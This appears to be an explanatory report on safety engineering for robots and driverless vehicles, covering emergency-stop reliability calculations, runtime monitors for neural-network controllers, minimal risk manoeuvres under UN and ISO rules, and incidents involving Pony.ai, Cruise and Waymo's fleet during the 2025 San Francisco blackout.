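Carmakers use a third scale, the *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs) in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers choose a level from A to D based on how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. A hazard gets ASIL D, the highest level, only if it has the worst rating on all three. A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so its designers can seldom use the third factor to justify a much lower level.

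The ASIL D target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate falls in the SIL 4 range, but engineers usually compare ASIL D with SIL 3, and no official conversion exists. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. Waymo's flooded-road defect seems to fall under ISO 21448.

### The chance that a rarely used stop fails

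Failures per hour are a sensible measure for a light curtain that people cross many times a day. An emergency stop may go unused for more than a year, so the useful measure is the probability that it fails when someone presses it. Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* derives approximate formulas for this case.

Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the time between full tests of the stop. Immediately after a test, the channel works. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is close to λt as long as λT stays below about 0.1. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average over the interval is half of λT:

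One channel: probability of failure ≈ λT/2

If two channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and the average of that is (λT)²/3. A common cause disables both channels together, as if they were a single channel with the failure rate βλ. Adding the two gives

Two channels: probability of failure ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is 8,760 hours (one year) and β is 5%, one channel fails with probability 0.00876/2, or about 0.0044, which is roughly once in 230 attempts. With two channels, independent failures contribute 0.000026 and common-cause failures 0.000219, for a total of about 0.00024, or roughly once in 4,100 attempts.

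The second channel makes the stop about 18 times as reliable. If the channels were fully independent, it would be 171 times as reliable. Common causes account for about 90% of the remaining risk, so a third identical channel would hardly help, lowering the total only to 0.00022. Reducing β from 5% to 2% would lower it to 0.00011. Making the two channels more different from each other is usually better than adding another copy.

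Common causes also account for most dangerous failures of redundant stops in frequent use. When Lundteigen adds a second contactor to the saw and sets β, the fraction of failures with a common cause, at 10%, common causes contribute about 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ of the pair's 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

The test interval also matters. If nobody tests the single-channel stop for ten years, the average probability of failure rises to about 0.044, and the chance that the stop no longer works at the end of that time is about one in twelve. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the full versions of these formulas, which also count the time a channel is out of action for repair.

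### Testing the stop

Much of the calculation depends on the diagnostics working as the designer expects. Testers check this through *fault injection*, in which they create faults on purpose. They cut one of the two wires from the emergency-stop button, connect the two channels to each other, hold a contactor closed or delay the messages between controller and drive. After each fault, the robot should either stop or still be able to stop, and where the design calls for it, the controller should prevent a restart until someone repairs the fault.

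Testers also measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels. Both are normally greatest at the heaviest load, the highest speed and the longest reach. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 requires robot makers to publish figures at about a third, two-thirds and all of the maximum load, speed and reach. The installer needs the stopping time to work out where to put the light curtain. Someone has to repeat the measurements later, because brake wear, a heavier tool or a faster program can lengthen the stop.

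Power and communication failures need their own tests. Lundteigen lists the European Union's Machinery Directive requirements: a loss of power must not create a hazard, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and a machine under wireless control must stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signal. Testers therefore cut the power while a loaded arm is moving at full speed and check that the brakes hold. Then they restore the power and check that nothing moves. They should test a wireless link with a weak, intermittent signal as well as a complete loss of signal. They also have to check whether a walking robot stays upright when the link fails.

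#### Proof tests in service

The T in the formulas is the interval between *proof tests*, which check for failures that the diagnostics cannot find. A proof test should cover everything from the button to the brake. Pressing the button while the robot is idle shows that the contacts open, but not that the brakes can stop a loaded arm. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the failures that an incomplete test misses "residual failures". Suppose the annual test of the single-channel stop above finds only 90% of hidden failures, and the other 10% accumulate over a ten-year service life. The average probability of failure is then about 0.0083, nearly double the figure for a complete test.

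Daily use can partly replace these tests. If a single-channel protective stop fails, somebody will probably notice the next time it should activate. A two-channel stop still works after one channel fails, so the first failure can stay hidden unless the controller monitors both channels. Lundteigen suggests renewing the components of frequently used functions about every ten years, or sooner if the manufacturer's safety manual requires it.

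#### Who checks the work

Under the Machinery Directive, makers of most machines can assess the machines themselves and sign a declaration that they conform. A new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, requires independent assessment for a short list of products, including safety components whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning. For road vehicles in Europe, a type-approval authority or its technical service carries out or witnesses the tests.

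Responsibility can also move to the customer. A factory that modifies a robot's functions, or combines machines it bought separately, may legally become the machine builder and have to assess the result. When a manufacturer sells a fleet to hundreds of factories, its test reports describe the stops as designed, and each factory needs proof tests to check whether they still work after five years.

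### Monitors for learned controllers

Many newer robots rely on neural networks to recognise objects or control their movements, and nobody can check every situation such a network might encounter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither testing nor verification before deployment can guarantee that a learned system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues add in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that neural networks usually run on large operating systems such as Linux, with many third-party libraries, unpredictable delays and more openings for an attacker.

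Designers therefore usually keep the learned controller outside the certified path and let a simpler system override it. In the *Simplex architecture*, also known as runtime assurance, the learned controller runs the machine in normal operation. A second, simpler controller can stop the machine or return it to a safe condition, and a monitor switches control between the two. Engineers first used the pattern to try out new controllers and to update control software while a system was running. It also suits fleets, because a manufacturer can frequently replace the learned controller without redesigning the monitor, as long as the monitor's assumptions about the robot still hold.

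Nesti and colleagues put all three parts on one chip and tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. A *hypervisor*, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, stopped a crash or attack on the learned controller's Linux side from spreading to the safety functions. But both sides still depend on the same chip, so a hardware fault could disable both at once.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while that controller can still recover the machine, but if it switches too early, the learned controller gets little use. A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of conditions from which it can recover the machine. The monitor predicts the machine's condition a short time ahead and hands over control if the prediction falls outside the backup controller's region.

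#### A test on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a monitor on a wheeled robot intended for parcel deliveries. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path to avoid leaving the pavement. The team first ran 4,000 simulations with a fault that reversed the steering command for up to three seconds. The simulated robot moved exactly as the team's equations predicted. The monitor kept every run within the limit by looking only 0.05 seconds, or one control step, ahead.

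The real robot did much worse. The team drove it around circular tracks, varied how far ahead the monitor predicted, and injected five to ten faults for each combination of settings and track.

| Prediction time | Largest deviation from the path | Within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | No |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | No |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | Not always |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | Yes |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot needed more warning than they predicted. The team found a long enough prediction time by experiment. A proof that covered the real robot would have to include these effects, which Jäger and colleagues leave to future work. A heavier load or wet pavement could require a prediction time longer than 0.75 seconds.

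The team then let a neural network drive, trained on recordings of a person steering the robot. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Apart from false triggers at the start and end of the route, the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These runs show that the monitor let the network drive most of the time, but three runs are too few to show how often the monitor would fail. The earlier fault tests are better evidence that it can rescue the robot. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

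#### When the monitor is also a neural network

The monitor for humanoid stops described earlier is a neural network, which makes it harder to certify. Sun and colleagues tested it on five new recordings from a real Unitree G1. It recognised 94.1% of the states from which the robot could not stop safely, but only 70.0% of the safe states, so it would have raised a false alarm in the other 30%. In simulation, greater friction between the robot's feet and the floor reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the feet gripped and the robot tripped.

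Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, because in simulation its most cautious setting recognised more than 99% of unsafe states. This argument is weak because the monitor also rejected 38% of safe states at that setting, and it scored below 99% on the real robot. More fundamentally, SIL 2 covers the whole stop function, including hardware failures, diagnostics and the software development process. For a monitor that runs continuously, the standard also limits dangerous failures per hour, and the percentage of states classified correctly cannot show whether the monitor meets that limit.

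### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can act only on hazards that its sensors detect and its designers specified. The delivery robot's monitor measured the robot's distance and angle from its planned path. If a child had stepped onto that path, the robot could have hit the child while staying within the monitor's limits.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states such limits for a driverless-car design. A conventional program checks the data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and brakes if the car's neural network has missed an obstacle. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller to guarantee detection, which limits the speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time.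 The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

Such a program can brake too often, for instance for an object in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the program use the neural network's lane markings, although certification standards normally bar the safety layer from using information that nobody can verify. They prove that the original guarantee still holds as long as lane detection is correct when obstacle detection fails. The proof treats the two as independent, but in their test system one network does both from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a damaged camera could plausibly affect both. The car might then ignore an obstacle directly ahead because it places the obstacle in the wrong lane.

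Better sensors would not solve every such problem. The Waymo car in the flood incident had detected the water, so a monitor would have needed a rule against driving into it. Rules that are too strict can also cause accidents, as in the Pony.ai crash that began with a rounding discrepancy.

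## How a driverless vehicle reaches a safe condition

A driverless car is usually moving among other vehicles when it detects a fault, so it has to keep driving until it has stopped somewhere tolerably safe, rather than just switch off its motor. SAE International, the engineering society whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, calls this stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. The driving needed to reach it is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

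### What "minimal risk" means

J3016 describes the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). At Level 3 of SAE's scale, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when the system asks. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without that person's help.

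How a driverless vehicle should stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In BSI's glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*, for example, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

A minimal risk condition is the least risky option available to the car, but it may still be dangerous. If a car's steering fails in a tunnel, for example, its best option may be to stop in the lane, where it could be hit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* therefore distinguishes the minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the risk is acceptably low.

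The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) pointed out that "minimal risk condition" in J3016 could mean either the best stop a particular system can manage or the stop that people should be able to expect from it. Under the first reading, a manufacturer could fit poor backup equipment, and a car that stopped in a fast lane would still meet the definition. Under the second reading, someone has to set a minimum, and regulators have mostly avoided doing so.

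*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a proposal from earlier research to judge these stops by how often they happen, how risky the location is and how readily someone resolves them. This approach works well for a fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops in a traffic lane once every 1,000 driving hours and stands there for 15 minutes. While the fleet is driving, an average of 1,000 cars × 0.001 stops per hour × 0.25 hours = 0.25 cars are blocking a lane at any moment. With 20,000 cars, the average is five. The number at a given moment can be far higher if a shared cause stops many cars at once.

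### From the fault to the standstill

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are problems with the car or its surroundings that arise within the operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for), such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link, flash ice or a fog bank. Others arise when the car reaches the edge of that domain, for instance when it is about to leave the approved roads. The rest are events that the designers underestimated or never considered.

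The driving system detects these conditions by checking its own components, comparing sensors with one another and comparing the car's position and the weather with its approved limits. It then has to work out what the car can still do, because that determines which stops are available. A car that has lost its rear sensors can brake in its lane, but it can't detect whether a lane change would put it in front of a lorry.

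| Where the car stops | What must still work | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, without steering | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Traffic behind hits it |
| On the shoulder | The same, plus a view to the side and rear | The shoulder is narrow or blocked |
| Off the road, such as in a car park | Almost everything, for several minutes | Something else fails on the way |
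| At its destination | Everything the route requires, perhaps at a lower speed | Something else fails, over a longer drive |

Stops further down the table usually leave the car in a better place but require it to drive for longer with a fault. Finishing the trip makes sense if, for example, one camera has failed and the others still cover its field of view. Kröger and Brettin describe research on "restricted" design domains, in which a damaged car keeps driving under tighter limits.

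The choice of stopping place can change during the manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder may find a broken-down van there, so it needs to be able to stop in its lane at any point. Once it has stopped, it has to hold its position (normally with the parking brake), warn other drivers and report its location to the operator's staff.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) criticises an assumption behind this procedure, that less movement means less risk. This is true only if the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. Where police or firefighters are directing traffic, a car that stops because it cannot interpret the situation may block the people trying to clear the road.

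### Backup brakes, steering, power and computing

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the brake booster fails, the driver can still brake by pressing the pedal harder, and if the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort. A driverless car needs machinery to provide this backup braking and steering.

Designers typically provide two units that can each build up brake pressure, and a steering motor with two sets of windings and electronics. Each set has its own power supply, and a switch or fuse between the supplies prevents a short circuit in one from draining the other. Once applied, the parking brake stays on without power, like the spring-closed brakes of a robot arm.

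A backup computer takes over if the main one fails. In one common arrangement, the main computer calculates a path to a safe stop many times a second and sends it to the backup. If the main computer stops sending paths, the backup follows the last one it received. That path may be out of date within a second or two, for example because a cyclist has moved into it. The backup is much more useful if it has its own sensors and can at least brake for an obstacle.

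The backup only has to work for a short time, so the greater danger is that it has already failed when the car needs it. For example, a backup brake unit that fails on average once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) has a chance of about 10⁻⁵ / 60, or one in six million, of failing during a one-minute manoeuvre. But if the car tests the unit only every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed when needed is about 10⁻⁵ × 100 / 2, or one in 2,000. Testing the unit before every trip therefore reduces the risk far more than making it sturdier, though neither protects against a common-cause failure.

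J3016 also covers a complete failure of the driving system. The last resort is a *failure mitigation strategy*, a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system, which brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. The car does not look for a good place to stop because the system that would find one has failed.

### How a false alarm crashed a Pony.ai car

A shutdown that leaves nothing in control can end in a crash, as it did for a Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, in October 2021. The car had turned right and was changing lanes when a diagnostic check wrongly reported a mismatch in its position. The driving system shut down, and less than two and a half seconds later the car hit the centre divider and a street sign. No other vehicle was involved.

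The check was too sensitive, but the software's response to the alarm was the more serious error. A doubtful position reading would have justified slowing down, comparing the reading with the other sensors, or stopping in the lane. Instead, the software stopped driving altogether in the middle of a steering manoeuvre.

Even a crude backup that only applied the brakes might have helped. A car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, but braking at 4 m/s², a moderately firm rate, would stop it in 24 metres. Whether that would have saved the Pony.ai car depends on its actual speed and on where its wheels were pointing.

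Pony.ai corrected the software and recalled it in March 2022. The recall covered three vehicles and was the first in the United States for an automated driving system. A person in the driver's seat would have had little chance of preventing the crash, with only 2.5 seconds to notice that the car had stopped steering, take the wheel and correct its course. International rules for cars with a driver on board allow at least 10 seconds.

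### The motorway stop in UN Regulation 157

Those rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. The driver activates such a system on a road without pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can then stop driving but must be able to take over. The regulation does not cover robotaxis, but it defines a minimal risk manoeuvre in more detail than the newer rules for driverless cars. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The Council of the European Union listed the regulation among many due for amendment in June 2026.

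When the system can no longer continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, for which the regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² of deceleration. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops in a distance *d* and a time *t*:

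d = v² / (2a) and t = v / a

A speed of 130 km/h is 36.1 metres per second, so

d = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres and t = 36.1 / 4 ≈ 9 seconds

The distance before braking begins is more than twice as long. The table describes a car that holds 130 km/h until the earliest moment the manoeuvre may start.

| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A light comes on, with a sound or vibration | 0 m |
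| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes a vibration or similar signal | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Braking begins and the hazard lights come on | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car stands still | 524 m |

When a handover is known in advance, such as at a motorway exit, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit. At 130 km/h, that means at least half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down while waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder.

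The 4 m/s² target protects the traffic behind. When a collision is imminent, a separate emergency braking function may use the full force of the brakes. At 8 m/s², the car would stop from 130 km/h in about 81 metres, but a driver following too closely would have half as long to react.

#### Moving to the shoulder

The car must stop in the place that reduces the risk most "under the given circumstances". The regulation's list includes the emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the area beside the road, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking.

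Changing lanes is harder for a car that has already slowed down. The regulation requires the system to assume that a fast vehicle may be approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the assumed speed is 160 km/h. The system should avoid forcing that vehicle to brake at more than 3.7 m/s², and should keep a minimum gap between the two. If Δv is the difference between their speeds in metres per second and v is the car's own speed, the sensors must see back at least

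(0.4 × Δv) + Δv² / (2 × 3.7) + (0.5 × v)

for a move into a slower lane. The first term allows 0.4 seconds for the approaching driver to react, the second covers the braking and the third is a gap of half a second. A car still doing 130 km/h needs to see about 31 metres behind it. At 80 km/h it needs about 87 metres, because the approaching vehicle is catching up much faster. A car with damaged rear sensors might therefore do better to change lanes first and brake afterwards. But the regulation normally bars a lane change in the first three seconds of the manoeuvre, unless the shoulder is about to end, a failure makes it urgent or the move is no riskier than an ordinary lane change.

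During the lane change, the car's indicators replace the hazard lights, which come back on afterwards. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

#### How authorities test it

The manufacturer must satisfy a technical service, an independent testing body that works for the approval authority. The service's experts inspect the safety design and the documents behind it, then test the car on a track and on public roads. Some requirements have a clear pass mark. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 5 km/h.

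Testers can measure the timing of the warnings, the deceleration and the hazard lights, but they have no comparable measure for the choice of stopping place. The place with the least risk depends on the traffic, the weather and the fault, so assessors rely largely on their own judgement of the manufacturer's reasoning to decide whether the car chose correctly.

### Where newer rules let a driverless car stop

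ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres by type. It sets performance requirements and test procedures for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

The straight stop is suitable only at low speeds or on straight roads. A car that brakes in a straight line over a distance d on a bend of radius R ends up about d² / (2R) to the side of its lane. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car stopping from 60 km/h ends up 0.6 metres off course. From 130 km/h, it ends up 13 metres off course, which could take it off the road or across several lanes.

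According to Kröger and Brettin, a second part of the standard, still a draft, covers stops on the shoulder. The published tests therefore apply to the stops that are easiest to carry out, which often leave the car in the worst place.

#### The UN regulation for driverless systems

On 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving, the UN's vehicle-standards forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems. It is not yet in force. The countries concerned have six months to object to the text, which will become Regulation 185, from the date of a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

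A companion text, a global technical regulation, is adopted through a different legal process. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries that have joined a separate 1998 agreement, such as the United States, begin their own procedures to adopt all or part of the regulation. They can also decline to adopt it if they give the reason in writing.

Both texts use the term *mitigated risk condition*. They distinguish driving features that rely on a person to take over from those that do not, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an overview by a vehicle-security company. In a paper submitted in April 2026, SAE stated that both kinds must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes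 the paper as correcting draft guidance that had implied a lower standard for one kind.

The regulation does not define a safe location. According to proposed guidance, it specifies when a car must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists the guidance's examples: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. In each case, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on.

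This flexibility is sensible, since no fixed list of places would suit both a motorway and a narrow city street. But a fleet could repeatedly stop in bad places without its approval authority learning of it from the reports manufacturers must file. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but SAE noted that they need not report a car that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records the same exemption for conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

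Approval relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The rules still include some numerical values. For example, an amendment to the global technical regulation proposed in May 2026 lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² alongside the fallback in one of its annexes (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

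#### China's mandatory standard

China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems on 4 August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to Level 3 and 4 passenger and goods vehicles, but not to automated parking, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads before deploying them. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

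As both outlets reported it, the ministry's announcement did not specify permitted stopping places or a specific test of the stop. China's delegate had told a UN working group in January that the national rule builds on the draft global technical regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese rule may therefore treat stops in a similar way to the UN draft, with more precise requirements.

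#### California's duty to describe the stop

Under the 2026 rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer applying to deploy its cars must describe how they react outside their operational design domain and how they recognise weather that calls for a minimal risk condition. For driverless cars, it must also explain what happens after they reach that condition, including which staff do what. The explanation must cover lost communications, hardware and software failures, and stops that remote staff request.

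A separate description must explain how the car comes to a controlled stop when the driving system fails in a way that endangers people. It must include how the car moves a safe distance from active traffic lanes "to the extent practicable", and which systems keep it going until it reaches a suitable place. This is the clearest preference for leaving the lane in any of these rules, although the words "to the extent practicable" allow a badly damaged car to stop where it is.

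Each manufacturer certifies that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that its cars are safe, and most applicants must first have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles across the intended operational design domain. The DMV does not run a standard stopping test. Applicants with a Level 4 system must also submit a summary of every immobilization, or stranding in a live lane, in the previous 12 months. Unlike a written description, these summaries give the DMV evidence about stops on real roads.

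### Why the Cruise car moved again

Prioritizing clearing the lane can be dangerous after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath it.

The car's software registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over and clear the lane. The car had also lost track of the pedestrian and did not detect that she was underneath. It therefore started a minimal risk manoeuvre and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again.

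The brakes, steering and computers all worked as instructed, so more backup hardware would not have prevented the dragging. The car needed a better way to identify what it had hit, or a rule to stay stopped when it could not. A human driver who felt such an impact would probably have got out to look.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of a defect in the collision-detection subsystem. The update made the cars remain stationary after collisions of this kind. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for a single car, but a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles, so it could have such a collision as rarely as once every two years or as often as five times a year.

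However, a car that stays put after a minor scrape may block a lane unnecessarily. The draft global technical regulation nevertheless requires a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the rule assumes such a person will be nearby, although emergency response times vary widely.

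The objection has some merit on an isolated highway at night, where a stopped car could cause a second crash, but much less when the car may have hit a person. Remote staff could often tell these cases apart using the cameras, if the cameras show the area around the wheels and staff keep the car still until they have looked.

It is unclear whether Regulation 157 would have prevented the second movement. The regulation bans a car from moving off without manual input after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it allows for a car driving off again automatically after emergency braking. It also requires the system to respond, for instance by stopping, to any collision that a careful human driver would notice, but meeting that requirement also depends on the car recognising what has happened.

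### Leaving the stop

European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after an operator or the car's self-checks have confirmed that the cause is gone. The stricter ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. Kröger and Brettin show that the details differ between countries. In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvre that the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, if the driving system cannot move the car away, only a driver who is physically present may move it.

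The rules are least helpful when the fault is partial. Suppose a car has stopped because it lost one of its two power supplies, but it can still drive normally on the other. The cause of the stop is still present, so under the EU rule the car should stay where it is, perhaps in a live lane. Driving 500 metres to a car park might be safer, but if the remaining supply failed, the car would have no brakes or steering. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for this decision in the European, German, Swiss or US rules they examined, or in the main safety standards.

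The decision therefore falls to an operator who may have been idle a minute earlier, may be looking after several cars at once, and must rely on data from a vehicle that has just reported a fault. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely under these conditions, though less so as operators gain experience. They think cars could eventually make more of these decisions themselves, but that outside help will be indispensable at least while the cars are being introduced.

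## What happens when many vehicles stop at once

A driverless car that stops in a lane usually causes only a short delay. Other drivers steer around it until a remote assistant gets it moving or a crew drives it away. This works because most traffic is still flowing. If hundreds of cars stop together, there may be no free lane to steer into, the assistants receive more requests than they can answer, and the crews are stuck in the same traffic. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, clearing 100 cars takes five hours.

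Two cars stopped side by side may block an ambulance that could get past one. Getting out of a stopped car is harder for a passenger on an elevated road with traffic on both sides than on a quiet street.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

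Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing, and waits at the intersection for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's public account of the blackout. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused so many requests in a short period that a backlog formed.

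The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA submitted on behalf of itself and the city's emergency management, fire and police departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
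| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and starts parking its cars or calling them back |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. and had its fleet back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

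The suspension stopped new rides, but cars were still on the streets. A car heading to a kerb or depot might have to cross several dark intersections and could get stuck at any of them. This may partly explain why reports peaked after 5:55 p.m., although some people were probably reporting cars that had stalled earlier.

#### Blocked ambulances, fire engines and buses

Dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

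At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a burning building in Chinatown, and the city sent robotaxi companies the first of two messages to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire units on Grant Avenue anyway. A dispatcher who called the hotline was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency lines were taking about 40% more calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours with the locations of stalled cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Passengers also had trouble getting through to customer support. Fortune (2025) described one who gave up after about three minutes,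 got out and walked home.

Stalled Waymo cars also blocked city transit vehicles in at least seven incidents and held one up for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA considers this an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything, but it concedes that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

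Waymo's hotline had already had problems during an emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

#### Whether 1,500 robotaxis stalled

Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and 829 of them drove in the blackout area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, which is almost certainly a misreading.

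The figure seems to come from the 1,593 "stoppage events" that Waymo reported. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The average was just under two per car. Waymo added that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that it cannot always tell whether a car needed the help.

Even a correct count is a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed traffic, because a two-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop each count once. Waymo at first claimed the stoppage data was confidential, then released the total. At the hearing it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

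In over 96% of the stoppage events, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, no more than 63 cases. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, so the two accounts agree if the number was exactly 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

### Koopman's criticism and Waymo's reply

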